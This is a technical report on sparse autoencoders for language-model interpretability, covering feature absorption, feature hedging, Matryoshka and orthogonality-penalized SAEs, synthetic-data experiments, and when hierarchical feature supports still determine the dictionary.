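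δ(2(1 − P) + λ/√(1 + δ²)) = λP.

| P(parent \| child) | Best δ for λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 0.01 (independent) | 0.0005 |
| 0.66 (average Gemma pair at layer 13) | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 1 (strict) | 1 |

Some absorption lowers the loss in every row, because for small δ the error grows with δ² while the saving grows with δ. But the best amount of absorption is negligible for independent features and complete only for a strict child. Reducing λ to 0.01 lowers the best δ to 0.02 for the 80% pair and leaves it at 1 for the strict pair.

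First letters are therefore close to a worst case, because a given word always starts with the same letter. An absorption rate of 0.49 for letters doesn't imply a similar rate for looser hierarchies, such as topics and subtopics. The calculation covers only the L1 penalty, though, and an SAE that keeps a fixed number of latents active gains most by switching the parent's latent off completely.

### The HiPACE threshold

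Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, derive an exact threshold for something they also call absorption. They consider a family such as fruit, with apple, banana and pear as its children. The family has a shared direction v, and each child contributes v + αrᵢ, where the directions rᵢ are orthogonal to v and to each other. The constant α sets how much the children differ. If k children are active at once,

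y = kv + α Σ rᵢ, summing over the active children.

They charge λ for each active latent, whatever its activation, and compare two dictionaries. One has a column v + αrᵢ for each child and reconstructs the sample exactly at a cost of λk. The other has only the column v. It costs λ but leaves a squared error of α²k. The single column is cheaper when λ exceeds

λ_c = α²k/(k − 1).

With α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 for two active children and 0.33 for four. With only one active child there is no threshold, because the single column always gives a higher loss.

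This differs from the "short" example, where the child has its own latent, which absorbs the letter S, and the parent's latent does not activate. Above the threshold, the whole family collapses into one shared direction, and the children have no latents of their own. Zhang and colleagues themselves distinguish their definition from Chanin and colleagues'.

The comparison also omits a faithful dictionary, which would have separate columns for v and each rᵢ. The child columns v + αrᵢ already carry the parent's direction, so the dictionary preferred below the HiPACE threshold is fully absorbed in Chanin and colleagues' sense. A faithful dictionary's penalty would be λ(k + 1), which is more than the absorbed dictionary's λk for every positive λ. In this model, then, absorption of the "short" kind has no threshold, and λ_c is the point where a coarser dictionary replaces the absorbed one.

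Zhang and colleagues tested the formula on 30 combinations of family size and α², with 20,000 synthetic samples for each. They computed which dictionary had the lower loss on each sample, then found the λ at which the single column gave the lower loss on half of the samples with two or more active children. These values differed from the formula's predictions by a median of 2.6% and at most 5.3%.

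This test compares the losses of two fixed dictionaries without training any, so it mainly confirms that the most common value of k can substitute for the whole range. Zhang and colleagues also trained SAEs on 16 of the combinations, and in 12 of them the crossover came within one active latent of the prediction. In the other four, which all had families of 16 children, the SAEs kept a latent for the parent alongside latents for what was specific to each child. This is closer to the faithful dictionary than either option in the theorem is.

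To look for the same pattern in a language model, they tested SAEs trained on the small model Pythia-160m, using families of nouns from WordNet, a database of word meanings. For each family, they measured how much better the decoder directions matched the parent than its children on average. This gap was smaller in families with a higher predicted threshold, as the theory implies. On held-out families, the correlation between the gap and the predicted threshold was −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11, after controlling for family size. Random groups of words did not show these correlations.

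These correlations are strong, but Zhang and colleagues chose a different way of computing the family's direction at each layer, and they adopted this kind of measure only after family size had dominated the one they originally registered. They made both choices before scoring the test families. The measure also describes the geometry of the decoder and does not show whether a parent's latent stops firing.

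### Matryoshka SAEs

Given the calculation above, one possible remedy is to make absorption increase the reconstruction loss. Bussmann and colleagues do this with Matryoshka SAEs. The first group of latents has to reconstruct the activation alone, then the first and second groups together, and so on. The loss adds up the errors from all these reconstructions. Their largest SAE has 65,536 latents, with group boundaries at 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720.

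Suppose the parent's latent is in the first group and the child's is in a later one. On a child sample from the example pair, the first reconstruction has a squared error of 1 if the parent's latent fires, because only the child is missing, and 2 if it doesn't, because both features are missing. Absorption still reduces the number of active latents by one, but it now adds as much error as leaving out a whole feature.

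On Gemma-2-2B at layer 12, with an average of 40 active latents, the absorption rate was 0.49 for the BatchTopK SAE and 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE. The Matryoshka SAE needed only one latent per letter, while BatchTopK used about three. Bussmann and colleagues also give an example that doesn't involve spelling, from a small model trained on children's stories. A 300-latent SAE had a latent for female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a 1,000-latent SAE, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had a latent for "Lily" and kept the general one intact.

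The Matryoshka SAE's drawbacks were modest. It explained 70% of the variance in the activations, compared with 72% for BatchTopK, and took about 50% longer to train. *C2R* reports somewhat worse results. Of the SAEs it compared on the same model and layer, with 60 to 120 active latents, only the Matryoshka SAEs lowered the language model's performance when their reconstructions replaced the original activations.

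The protection also depends on which group each latent ends up in. More than half of the 65,536 latents are in the last group, and nesting doesn't help when a parent and child are both there. First-letter features are common and probably end up in an early group, so the test may overstate the benefit for rarer parents. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also points out that nesting doesn't guarantee the same useful latents across training runs or sparsity levels.

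### Penalties on similar latents

Absorption also makes the latents' decoder directions more similar. In the standing pair, the true directions are orthogonal, but the combined direction has a cosine of 0.71 with the parent's. *OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) therefore penalizes latents with similar decoder directions. Too strong a penalty wastes capacity. In *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026), an SAE with a strict orthogonality penalty used only about two thirds as many latents as one without it.

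Jin and colleagues' method, C²R, matches each latent with the one whose decoder direction is most similar. It measures each latent's activity as the L2 norm of its activations over a batch, adds the two latents' values, and multiplies the sum by the squared cosine between their decoder directions.

Jin and colleagues show that, without the cosine factor, the penalty on a parent and child grows with absorption only beyond a certain point, which depends on how active the parent is without the child. For the standing pair this point is halfway, and the faithful and fully absorbed solutions have the same penalty. With the cosine factor, the faithful solution has the lower penalty, because the factor is zero for that solution. Real pairs are usually more favourable than the standing pair. Their condition held in 88.1% of 4,555 absorption pairs, and in the median pair the point comes at about a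 tenth of full absorption.

In tests on Gemma-2-2B, Jin and colleagues found that C²R reduced absorption below the levels of both BatchTopK and OrtSAE without worsening reconstruction. Matryoshka SAEs had even lower absorption. They report that C²R also works on two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B.

A low absorption rate does not by itself show that a dictionary is good. In another of their experiments, removing the cosine factor or applying the penalty to all pairs sharply reduced absorption, but it also made reconstruction much worse and the remaining latents more similar to each other.

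Cosine penalties may also have little effect on cases like "short". If the "short" latent and the main S latent share only the S direction, the cosine between them is about 0.6 × 0.12, or 0.07, and its square is 0.005. Another latent, perhaps one for a related word, is likely to be closer, and C²R would then pair the "short" latent with that one. The penalties do lower the measured absorption rate, but probably more by acting on pairs in which the parent makes up a large part of the child's direction.

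Other designs change the encoder. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) uses matching pursuit, which subtracts each latent's contribution before picking the next, so the choice of a child feature's latent can depend on what the parent's latent has already reconstructed. But an absorbed dictionary would still reconstruct a child sample in one step instead of the two a faithful dictionary would need, so limiting the number of steps would still favor absorption.

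### A wrong objective or too little data

Absorption shows only that the wrong dictionary scores better on the training objective than the right one. The data may still determine the right dictionary, so it may still be possible to recover hierarchical features.

The soft pair in the table shows the difference. In 20% of its samples, the child occurs without the parent, and these samples contain the child's true direction. Within the family of weights considered there, only δ = 0 reconstructs every sample exactly, so the data determine the child's direction. But with λ = 0.1, the loss is lowest at δ = 0.16. Reducing λ would bring this minimum closer to δ = 0, while adding samples would not.

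In a strict hierarchy, every value of δ reconstructs the data exactly. Peng and colleagues described the same ambiguity in the opposite direction, with the child's column tilting away from the parent's. Here the child's column tilts towards the parent's, and the parent's coefficient shrinks to compensate. The data alone allow a wider range of solutions in this direction, and the L1 penalty selects the absorbed end of that range. A different objective can select the other end. On synthetic data from a strict hierarchy, Bussmann and colleagues' Matryoshka SAE recovered directions close to the true ones, while a standard SAE with the same number of latents absorbed the parents.

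That result shows that recovery was possible with those samples and the one-layer encoder. It doesn't show that the samples alone were enough to identify the true dictionary, because the Matryoshka objective also favors general latents that can reconstruct on their own, and the synthetic features happened to fit that preference.

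## Experiments on synthetic data with known features

With synthetic data, researchers choose the features, their frequencies and how they depend on each other, then check whether an SAE finds them. Such experiments can in principle show whether dependence alone causes a failure, but several of them change more than the dependence, and SAEs sometimes fail even on fully independent features.

### Toy models of absorption

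In the simplest setup, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found that an SAE recovers four independent, orthogonal features. One feature is active on 25% of samples and the other three on 5% each, all with coefficients of 1. If one of the rarer features becomes a strict child of the common one but stays at 5%, so that only the dependence changes, an SAE with four latents absorbs the parent. The parent's latent has an activation of 0.99 when the parent is alone and 0 when the child is also present. The child's latent has an activation of 1.42, close to the √2 of the earlier calculation. The SAE still recovers the two independent features.

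The lift of this pair is only 4, so a small lift doesn't protect against absorption.

Absorption becomes partial when the parent's coefficient varies with a standard deviation of 0.1. If both coefficients equal 1, the parent's latent activates at 0.20. If the parent's coefficient drops to 0.75, its latent does not activate.

Absorption persists when the hierarchy is softened. When the parent accompanies the child 95% of the time and λ is 0.005, the parent's latent activates at 0.61 on samples with both features, which corresponds to a δ of about 0.4. The formula in the previous section gives a δ of 0.05 for these values, so it may understate absorption in soft hierarchies, unless the training code weighs the two parts of the loss differently. When λ is 0.02, the parent's latent does not activate on any sample that contains the child, even though the child sometimes occurs without the parent.

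### Tied weights

A fully absorbed parent latent has an encoder close to Aₚ − A꜀ and a decoder equal to Aₚ. An SAE with *tied weights* uses the same direction for both, so it can't represent this solution. In the four-feature model, a tied SAE recovers the parent and the strict child. It also recovers ten features in nine dimensions, where the directions must overlap slightly, but its reconstruction is then imperfect.

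Tying also helps when there are more latents than features. With four independent features and eight latents, an untied SAE learns a separate latent for two features occurring together, and turns off their individual latents when the combined latent fires. A tied SAE learns the four features and leaves the other latents unused.

Tying the encoder and decoder weights stops helping when there are too few latents. With 20 independent features and five latents, a tied SAE learns the five features with the largest frequency times squared magnitude, and represents them cleanly. If a sixth feature, too weak to get its own latent, is then made to fire whenever either of two represented features does, both of their latents take on part of its direction. Each also takes on a negative part of the other's direction, probably so that the missing feature isn't counted twice when both fire. The five latents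 remain orthogonal to each other, so a penalty on similar latents would not detect the problem.

SAEs for language models are probably in this position, because they almost certainly have fewer latents than the model has features. Tied SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B still showed patterns that looked like absorption.

### Feature hedging

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, reduce this problem to two orthogonal features and an SAE with a single latent. Ideally, the latent would represent only one feature, but it usually mixes the two, an effect they call *feature hedging*.

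A short calculation shows why. Suppose the latent has an activation of 1 exactly when feature 1 is active. The decoder direction that minimises the squared error is the average of the samples with feature 1 minus the average of those without it:

A₁ + [P(2 active | 1 active) − P(2 active | 1 inactive)] A₂.

The bracketed term is zero if the features are independent, positive if they tend to occur together, and negative if they tend to exclude each other. The decoder bias, a constant vector added to every reconstruction, accounts for the rest of feature 2. In the experiments, feature 1 is active on 25% of samples.

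| Relation | P(2 \| 1) | P(2 \| not 1) | Predicted share of A₂ | Trained latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | Feature 1 only |
| Feature 2 is a strict child | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | About ¼ of A₂ mixed in |
| Positive correlation | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Some A₂ mixed in if λ is low |
| Negative correlation | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | Some −A₂ mixed in |

The strict child's share is slightly above the prediction because the encoder also responds to the child, so the latent fires more strongly when both features are present. Accounting for this raises the predicted share to 0.24.

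For the standing pair, a single latent would point 32° away from the parent. The SVD made the same error on the parent's cluster because both find the direction with the largest mean square over the parent's samples. The mixture's squared error on the pair is 62% lower than that of a faithful parent latent.

A stronger sparsity penalty prevents hedging only when the correlation is positive and fairly weak. In that case, mixing in A₂ makes the latent fire on samples that contain only feature 2, which increases the penalty. A strict hierarchy has no such samples, and when the correlation is negative, the latent mixes in a negative share of A₂, which never makes it fire more often.

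With two latents instead of one, the SAE recovers both correlated features, even when λ is low and whether the correlation is positive or negative. In this model, ordinary correlation therefore doesn't prevent recovery when every feature has a latent, but a strict hierarchy leads to absorption.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Sparsity penalty | Reconstruction error |
| Latents available | One for each feature | Too few |
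| Effect on the parent's latent | Encoder changes, decoder stays correct | Both change in the same way |
| Dependence required | Strict or nearly strict hierarchy | Any correlation |
| In a wider SAE | Worse | Better |

To look for hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it. They also continued training a copy without the additions. If an old latent had partly encoded a missing feature, it should lose that feature's direction once a new latent represents the feature. They measured how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones, beyond what random directions would give. In Gemma-2-2B, this measure was far higher for SAEs with 4,096 or fewer latents than for wider ones, but still above zero at 65,536.

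In one case, a single added latent came to represent links to CSS stylesheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most of this direction represented "rel", the HTML attribute used in such links.

Despite their good results, Matryoshka SAEs are also prone to hedging, because their first group of latents has to reconstruct the activation alone, as a very narrow SAE would. Absorption gives the parent's encoder a negative share of the child and hedging gives it a positive share, so Chanin and colleagues tried to make the two cancel by changing the weight of the first group's loss. In a toy model with one parent and three equally common children, a weight of 0.25 gave an almost perfect SAE. When the children occurred in 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's samples, no single weight worked for all three, because the amount of hedging depends on P(child | parent), as the formula above shows. On Gemma-2-2B,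 a Matryoshka SAE that gave each group's loss about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger group's did better on several tests than either a standard SAE or an ordinary Matryoshka SAE.

### Too few active latents

Similar mixing occurs when every feature has a latent but too few latents may fire at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show this with five orthogonal features in 20 dimensions. Each feature is active on 40% of samples, so a sample contains two active features on average. They vary only the correlation between one feature and the other four, keeping all frequencies fixed, which makes this one of the cleanest tests of the effect of dependence.

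An SAE with an average of two active latents recovers all five features. With an average of 1.8, training moves the SAE away from the true dictionary even if it starts there. The latents for the other four features each mix in some of the first feature, with the same sign as the correlation between the two features. In a language model, a latent for French poetry might then contain a negative component of a "Harry Potter" feature because the two rarely occur together.

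A larger model has 50 features, of which 11 are active on average. When only five latents can be active, the trained SAE has a squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with the true directions has 4.88. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that the true dictionary isn't a local minimum when too few latents can be active. Raising the limit later doesn't fully correct the errors, but an SAE that starts with too many active latents and is then reduced to 11 finds the right features.

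This matters because nobody knows how many features are active in a language model's activations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that most SAEs in use have too few active latents. If so, correlation between features would distort these SAEs even if they were wide enough.

However, their smallest model includes only mild dependence. Features that are active on 40% of samples can't have a lift above 2.5, compared with 100 for the standing pair. The features are also orthogonal, so the results don't show what happens in superposition.

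### Plascencia's phase diagram

Plascencia tested SAEs on nested features in superposition to learn when an SAE recovers the true features and when it merges a parent feature with its child. The experiments followed a protocol that the mathematician Lionel Levine had proposed as an open problem.

The data have 256 features with random directions in 64 dimensions, grouped into 128 pairs. An adjustable fraction γ of the pairs is nested. Every feature is active independently with probability 1/32, except that the child in a nested pair also needs its parent to be active. Coefficients lie between 1 and 2. The SAE is a basic one with a ReLU and an L1 penalty, trained on 262,144 samples.

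Recovery requires each of the 256 features to have its own latent, with a cosine of at least 0.95 between the two. A merge requires a latent that is very close to a positive combination of two features and has a cosine of at most 0.9 with each feature. The absorbed direction (Aₚ + A꜀)/√2 would count as a merge.

Plascencia trained 200 SAEs under the exact protocol, 20 for each of ten combinations of settings. None recovered the dictionary or contained a merge. The table shows averages for six of the combinations. The last column is the reported density of the codes multiplied by the number of latents.

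| Fraction of pairs nested (γ) | λ | Latents | Median best cosine | Features matched | Active latents (true features) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 256 | 0.58 | 0.0% | 123 (8) |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 256 | 0.58 | 0.0% | 122 (6) |
| 1 | 0.01 | 256 | 0.47 | 0.0% | 115 (4) |
| 0.5 | 0.003 | 256 | 0.73 | 0.5% | 115 (6) |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 256 | 0.57 | 0.1% | 78 (6) |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 512 | 0.71 | 3.6% | 120 (6) |

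Requiring all 256 matches is strict, but a looser standard would not have changed the result much, because only 0.42% of features across the 200 SAEs had a matching latent. For comparison, 256 random directions would give a median best cosine of about 0.34, so the SAEs had learned only a little about the features.

Reconstruction was nevertheless almost perfect, probably because so many latents were active. In all ten combinations, more latents were active than there are dimensions (last column), which gives enough directions to reconstruct nearly any vector in the space. Plascencia calls this outcome a *diffuse phase*.

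Doubling the number of updates barely changed the median cosine for the combination with the best alignment, from 0.727 to 0.729. The protocol computes each update from the whole dataset, so Plascencia also tried the usual method of small random batches, which reached 0.739 about 64 times faster. The speedup made it practical to train 3,300 more SAEs, covering all 165 combinations in the protocol. Again there was no full recovery and no merge, though a third of these SAEs had only 128 latents and could not have recovered 256 features. The highest average share of matched features was 4.6%, at γ = 0, compared with a best of 4.5% at γ = 1.

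The results at γ = 0 matter most for the independence assumption because the supports there are fully independent, as most theorems require. The SAEs still failed, so dependence can't be the main cause of failure in this experiment.

The decline in median cosine from 0.58 to 0.47 may be caused by the rarity of child features rather than by nesting itself. When a pair becomes nested, the child's frequency drops from 1 in 32 to 1 in 1,024, so each nested child appears in only about 256 training samples. Plascencia points out this confound and proposes a control with matched frequencies.

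The results also don't rule out that SAEs merge nested features. The latents aligned so little with the features that absorption had hardly any faithful latents to act on. Levine's agenda includes a proof that the best dictionary for two nested features contains their joint direction, though the proof applies to ideal sparse coding rather than to a trained SAE.

### Recovery with independent supports

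Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, find a similar failure with other kinds of SAE. Their data have 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and the features activate independently of one another. The SAEs have the same number of latents as the data have features, and the same average number active.

When all features are equally frequent, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU (learned-threshold) SAEs explain about 67% of the variance but recover almost no features. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 features have a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent. TopK, which keeps exactly 20 latents active on every sample, recovers 99.9% of the features. The samples therefore contain enough information to find the dictionary, and a network with a one-layer encoder can learn it. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's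 stricter limit leaves less room for alternative solutions.

They then let frequencies vary from about 1 in 16 samples to 1 in 300,000. TopK's recovery falls to 43%, and the others recover 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them among the most frequent. Frequency alone can cause a large drop in recovery, so the confound in Plascencia's experiment is serious.

### Matching pursuit and SynthSAEBench

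*From Flat to Hierarchical* tests a strict hierarchy without superposition, using 20 features in 20 dimensions. Eleven of the features are parents, and three of these have three mutually exclusive children each. When all directions are orthogonal, standard and BatchTopK SAEs absorb the parents. Matryoshka SAEs sometimes avoid this, but their latents for siblings then point partly away from each other. The matching-pursuit SAE recovers every feature exactly.

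The previous section noted that limiting the number of matching-pursuit steps would favour absorption. This experiment has no fixed limit, and the encoder keeps selecting latents until almost nothing remains to reconstruct. Coefficients also vary independently, so one absorbed latent can't reconstruct every child sample. Two steps are enough when the parent and child latents are orthogonal, but an absorbed pair would usually leave a remainder. The matching-pursuit SAE also has tied weights, which prevented absorption in the toy models without any change to the encoder, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the success comes from matching pursuit.

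The experiment also varies "correlation", meaning the similarity between the directions of sibling features, not how often they occur together. Matching pursuit still recovers all features at a similarity of 0.3 but does worse at 0.6 and 0.9. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) uses the word in the same sense, and mixes a shared direction into every feature but chooses the active features uniformly at random. It also warns against comparing recovery scores between its correlation settings, because one latent can resemble several features when their directions are similar. Varying correlation in this sense tests incoherence rather than the independence of supports.

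Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, SynthSAEBench, varies the supports. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, of which 34 are active on average. It draws correlated Gaussian numbers, one per feature, and activates each feature whose number exceeds its threshold. The threshold depends only on the feature's frequency, so changing the correlations leaves all frequencies the same.

About two thirds of the features also belong to strict hierarchies with mutually exclusive siblings. These constraints would normally make child features rarer, so the benchmark raises their initial probability to compensate. Plascencia's design has no adjustment of this kind.

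Matryoshka SAEs do best on this data among SAEs with 4,096 latents, reaching an average F1 of about 0.88 when each latent serves as a detector for its closest feature. Linear probes trained with the correct labels reach 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. The features are therefore easy to read out with labels, but the SAEs, which are trained without them, don't fully find them.

Increasing the correlations has only a small effect. Most SAEs reconstruct slightly better and detect features slightly worse, as expected from hedging. But the correlations are weak. At the default setting, two positively correlated features that are each active on 1% of samples typically have a lift of about 1.4, and the typical lift stays below 2 even at the strongest setting. Many of the theorems would allow a lift that large. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that superposition and hierarchy, which they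 call a more extreme form of correlation, have a larger effect. They found the same ranking of SAE types with a deeper hierarchy, but they report no results without a hierarchy, so its effect is unmeasured.

Matching pursuit reconstructs best here but, despite its perfect recovery above, finds the features less well than most other types. As the number of dimensions falls and features overlap more, its reconstruction improves while its latents get worse. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that it uses accidental overlaps between directions to reduce the reconstruction error. The 20-feature experiment had no such overlaps between unrelated features, and it let the encoder run until it had finished, whereas here the encoder stops after a fixed number of steps.

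### Why the results disagree

The experiments differ in what they change and in how much the features interfere. If feature directions are random, the interference from k active features in n dimensions is typically about √(k/n) times the size of a single coefficient.

| Experiment | What changes | √(k/n) |
|---|---|---|
| Toy absorption with a strict child | Dependence only | None (orthogonal) |
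| Chanin and colleagues, hedging | Dependence and the frequency of feature 2 | None (orthogonal) |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, five features | Correlation only | None (orthogonal) |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, SynthSAEBench | Weak correlations, with hierarchy always present | 0.21 |
| Plascencia | Nesting and the child's frequency | 0.25–0.35 |
| Korznikov and colleagues | Frequencies, with supports always independent | 0.45 |

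In the orthogonal experiments, SAEs recover independent features, so any failure that appears when the features become dependent must come from the dependence or from a change in frequency. In Plascencia's data, interference is a problem even when the features are independent. If the encoder used the true directions and a threshold of 1, about eight absent features would exceed the threshold in a typical sample at γ = 0, about as many as are present.

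Interference can't be the whole explanation, though, because TopK succeeded where interference was strongest. The L1 penalty in Plascencia's experiment allowed more than 100 latents to be active in most settings, while TopK allowed exactly 20. Plascencia did not test TopK, so we don't know whether it would have recovered those features.

The measures of success differ as well. Plascencia requires a cosine of 0.95 for every feature, while SynthSAEBench averages over latents, so an SAE with 4,096 latents isn't penalized for the 12,000 or more features it leaves out. Shi and colleagues note that the best directions and the best detection require different numbers of active latents, even on the same data. In *SynthSAEBench*, making coefficients more variable similarly improved the directions but made detection worse.

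It is also unclear how well the tests used on language models track any of these measures. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses SynthSAEBench to check three of these tests against the true features. It does not check the first-letter absorption test, which would be hard to include because synthetic features have no spelling.

A cleaner test of hierarchy in superposition would start from data on which an SAE recovers independent features, such as the equal-frequency data where TopK succeeds. Some features would have to be made rarer to serve as children, since a strict child as frequent as its parent would fire every time the parent did. One dataset would make these rarer features children, and another would keep them independent at the same frequencies. If TopK recovered them only in the second dataset, hierarchy would be the cause.

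## When structured supports still determine the dictionary

Even a clean test of TopK would show only what TopK can recover. With unlimited samples and computing time, the only limit on what any method could recover is identifiability, which depends on what we require of an alternative dictionary that fits the same data. We might require it to use no more features per sample than the true dictionary, to keep all coefficients non-negative, or to match a particular value distribution. The same hierarchy can be ambiguous under one requirement and not under another.

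### The plane of a parent and its child

Take a strict hierarchy and ignore all other features. Samples with the parent alone lie on a line, which gives the parent's direction. Samples that also contain the child lie in the plane spanned by the two directions. They fix the plane but not the child's direction in it, because for any number t,

xₚAₚ + x꜀A꜀ = (xₚ − t x꜀)Aₚ + x꜀(A꜀ + tAₚ).

The right-hand side uses no more features than the left. The child's column tilts towards the parent's when t is positive, as in absorption, and away from it when t is negative, as in the identity of Peng and colleagues. Supports alone therefore allow the child's column to point in any direction in the plane except the parent's.

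Restricting the values rules out some of these tilts. The table lists the values of t for which the rival reproduces every sample and obeys the same restriction, which is on size in the last row and on sign in the others.

| Values of parent and child | Where the child's samples lie | Remaining t |
|---|---|---|
| Any numbers | Throughout the plane | All |
| Non-negative, with any ratio between them | Everywhere between the two directions | 0 or below |
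| Between 1 and 2 | In a patch between the two directions | ½ or below |
| Always 1 | At one point, Aₚ + A꜀ | 1 or below |
| Always +1 or −1, in all combinations | At four points, ±Aₚ ± A꜀ | 0 only |

Peng and colleagues allow a child to fire much more strongly than its parent, so for every positive t, xₚ − t x꜀ is negative in some samples. They therefore consider only tilts away from the parent.

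### What independent values add

If the coefficients of parent and child are independent among the samples that contain both, they settle the question. The rival's two coefficients have covariance

Cov(xₚ − t x꜀, x꜀) = −t Var(x꜀),

which is zero only at t = 0, as long as the child's strength varies. We can therefore take the parent's direction from the samples where it is alone, then tilt the child's column until the two coefficients are uncorrelated. A million samples contain the child of the standing pair 5,000 times. If both coefficients vary equally and nothing else is active, that is enough to find the child's direction to within about 0.8°.

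This answer holds only if the assumption does, but a text that is strongly about jazz is probably also strongly about music. If the two coefficients have a correlation of 0.5 and equal variance, the same procedure stops at t = 0.5, which leaves the child's column 27° too close to the parent's.

Independence can also help through statistics other than the covariance. *BLISS* (2026) describes a theorem for dictionaries that are not overcomplete. It requires the coefficients to be "sufficiently scattered", which roughly means that they spread widely in every direction. The true dictionary is then the one whose columns span the smallest volume when each feature's coefficients have a fixed total magnitude.

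For a strict pair, tilting the child's column changes neither the volume nor the child's coefficients, so the result depends on the average absolute value of xₚ − t x꜀. If both values follow the same bell curve around zero, this average is smallest at t = 0, and the method finds the child's direction. If they are ±1, the average is the same for every t between −1 and 1, because |1 − t| and |1 + t| average to 1 in that range. If they are positive, the average falls as t rises from zero, so a tilted column scores better. The data may determine the child's direction in all three cases, but the method finds it only in the first.

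The L1 objective of an SAE has a similar limitation, because the optimality condition that Dorrell derives rules out any latent that is active only when another is. Mutually exclusive latents satisfy this condition at any angle if each is off at least half the time.

Dorrell tested this on an SAE trained on GPT-2 small and found no violations in about 14 million pairs of latents. Violations appeared when the same SAE processed French Wikipedia. For example, a latent for French loan words fired every time a latent for words like "as" did. The objective would therefore produce no strict pairs on the training data whether or not the model's features form hierarchies.

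### Fixed positive values

When both coefficients always equal 1, the child's strength has no variance, so the covariance does not help. A million samples of the standing pair contain the vectors Aₚ and Aₚ + A꜀ 5,000 times each. These could come from a parent and a child, with 15,000 feature activations in total, or from two mutually exclusive features, "parent" and "parent plus child", with 10,000. Both explanations fit exactly, and the second is sparser. No analysis of these activations alone can show whether the model has one feature for words starting with S and another for "short", or one for "short" and another for all the other S-words.

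Requiring orthogonal columns would exclude the exclusive pair, whose directions are 45° apart, but would still allow the pair (Aₚ + A꜀)/√2 and (Aₚ − A꜀)/√2. The sum direction is active in all 10,000 samples, and the difference direction only in the 5,000 without the original child. This is another strict hierarchy with the same frequencies, but its child marks the absence of the original child. Requiring non-negative coefficients would not exclude it either. To exclude it, we would have to assume that a feature always fires with the same strength, because the sum direction has a coefficient of 0.71 in half of its samples and 1.41 in the rest.

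*Identifiability of Hierarchical Latent Attribute Models* (2019) describes the same kind of ambiguity in models used to analyse test results. The Q-matrix is a table of the skills each question requires. If one skill is a prerequisite for another, requiring both is equivalent to requiring only the more advanced one, so the answers determine the Q-matrix only up to a class of equivalent tables. The densest table in the class lists every prerequisite, and the sparsest leaves them out. Without a hierarchy, each class contains a single table.

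### Isolating a feature by its supports

Real samples contain many features besides one parent and one child, so the lines and planes become larger subspaces. If k features are active together in enough samples with varied values, those samples span a k-dimensional subspace. Under mild conditions on the dictionary, the subspaces of all supports that contain feature i intersect only in the span of the features those supports all share. If the supports share only feature i, the subspaces intersect in the line along Aᵢ.

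Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, call this the *singleton intersection property*. For every feature i, the supports containing i must have no other member in common. Their theorem extends a result for noiseless data by Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, and it assumes the following:

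- The data include a collection of supports of size k that has the singleton intersection property, with each feature in the same number r of them.
- Within the union of any two of these supports, different coefficients always give different samples.
- Each support has more than (k − 1) × C(m, k) samples, any k of which are linearly independent. C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from m.

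Any dictionary of m columns that reproduces the data with at most k features per sample then matches the true dictionary, up to the order and scale of the columns. If the data are noisy, the error in the columns grows in proportion to the noise.

The theorem puts no limit on how strongly features depend on each other. In one of Garfinkle and Hillar's examples, which fits the numbers used throughout this report, 10,000 features form a 100 × 100 grid, and the support of each sample is a whole row or column. Each feature belongs to two of the 200 supports, its row and its column, which have no other feature in common. If all supports are equally common, each feature is active in 1% of samples, and two features in the same row have a lift of 50. Features that share neither a row nor a column never occur together. Most of the earlier algorithms' conditions fail badly here, but the dictionary is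 unique. Even an alternative dictionary with 500 extra columns would have to contain at least 9,500 of the true ones.

The drawback is the number of samples. A rival dictionary could use a different support for each sample, so Garfinkle and Hillar require enough samples for at least k of them to share the same rival support. With m = 10,000 and k = 100, this takes more than 10²⁴³ samples for each true support. They report that in simulations with small collections of supports, a small fraction of the required number was nearly always enough. When the dictionary is not overcomplete, the known bounds are far lower. In *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning*, Cohen and Gillis (2018) require a number of samples proportional to the number of columns if the share of zero coefficients is fixed, even at 10%.

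Peng and colleagues prove a different kind of uniqueness that also covers rival dictionaries of other sizes. They assume that every possible set of K features occurs together with varied values, where K is the largest number active in any sample. Then a well-behaved rival that describes the data exactly can't use fewer than K features per sample, and if it has fewer columns than the true dictionary, it must use at least 2K for some samples. Their assumption is much stronger than the singleton intersection property, and in the example above it would require all of the roughly 10²⁴² possible supports instead of 200.

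### A strict child and a soft one

A strict child fails the singleton intersection property because every support that contains it also contains its parent. This failure alone doesn't prove that the child's direction is ambiguous, since Garfinkle and Hillar say they have shown only that their conditions are sufficient. The tilt does prove it, because A꜀ + tAₚ can replace the child's column A꜀ with the same supports, whatever the other features do. No theorem that relies on sparsity alone could therefore recover the child's direction.

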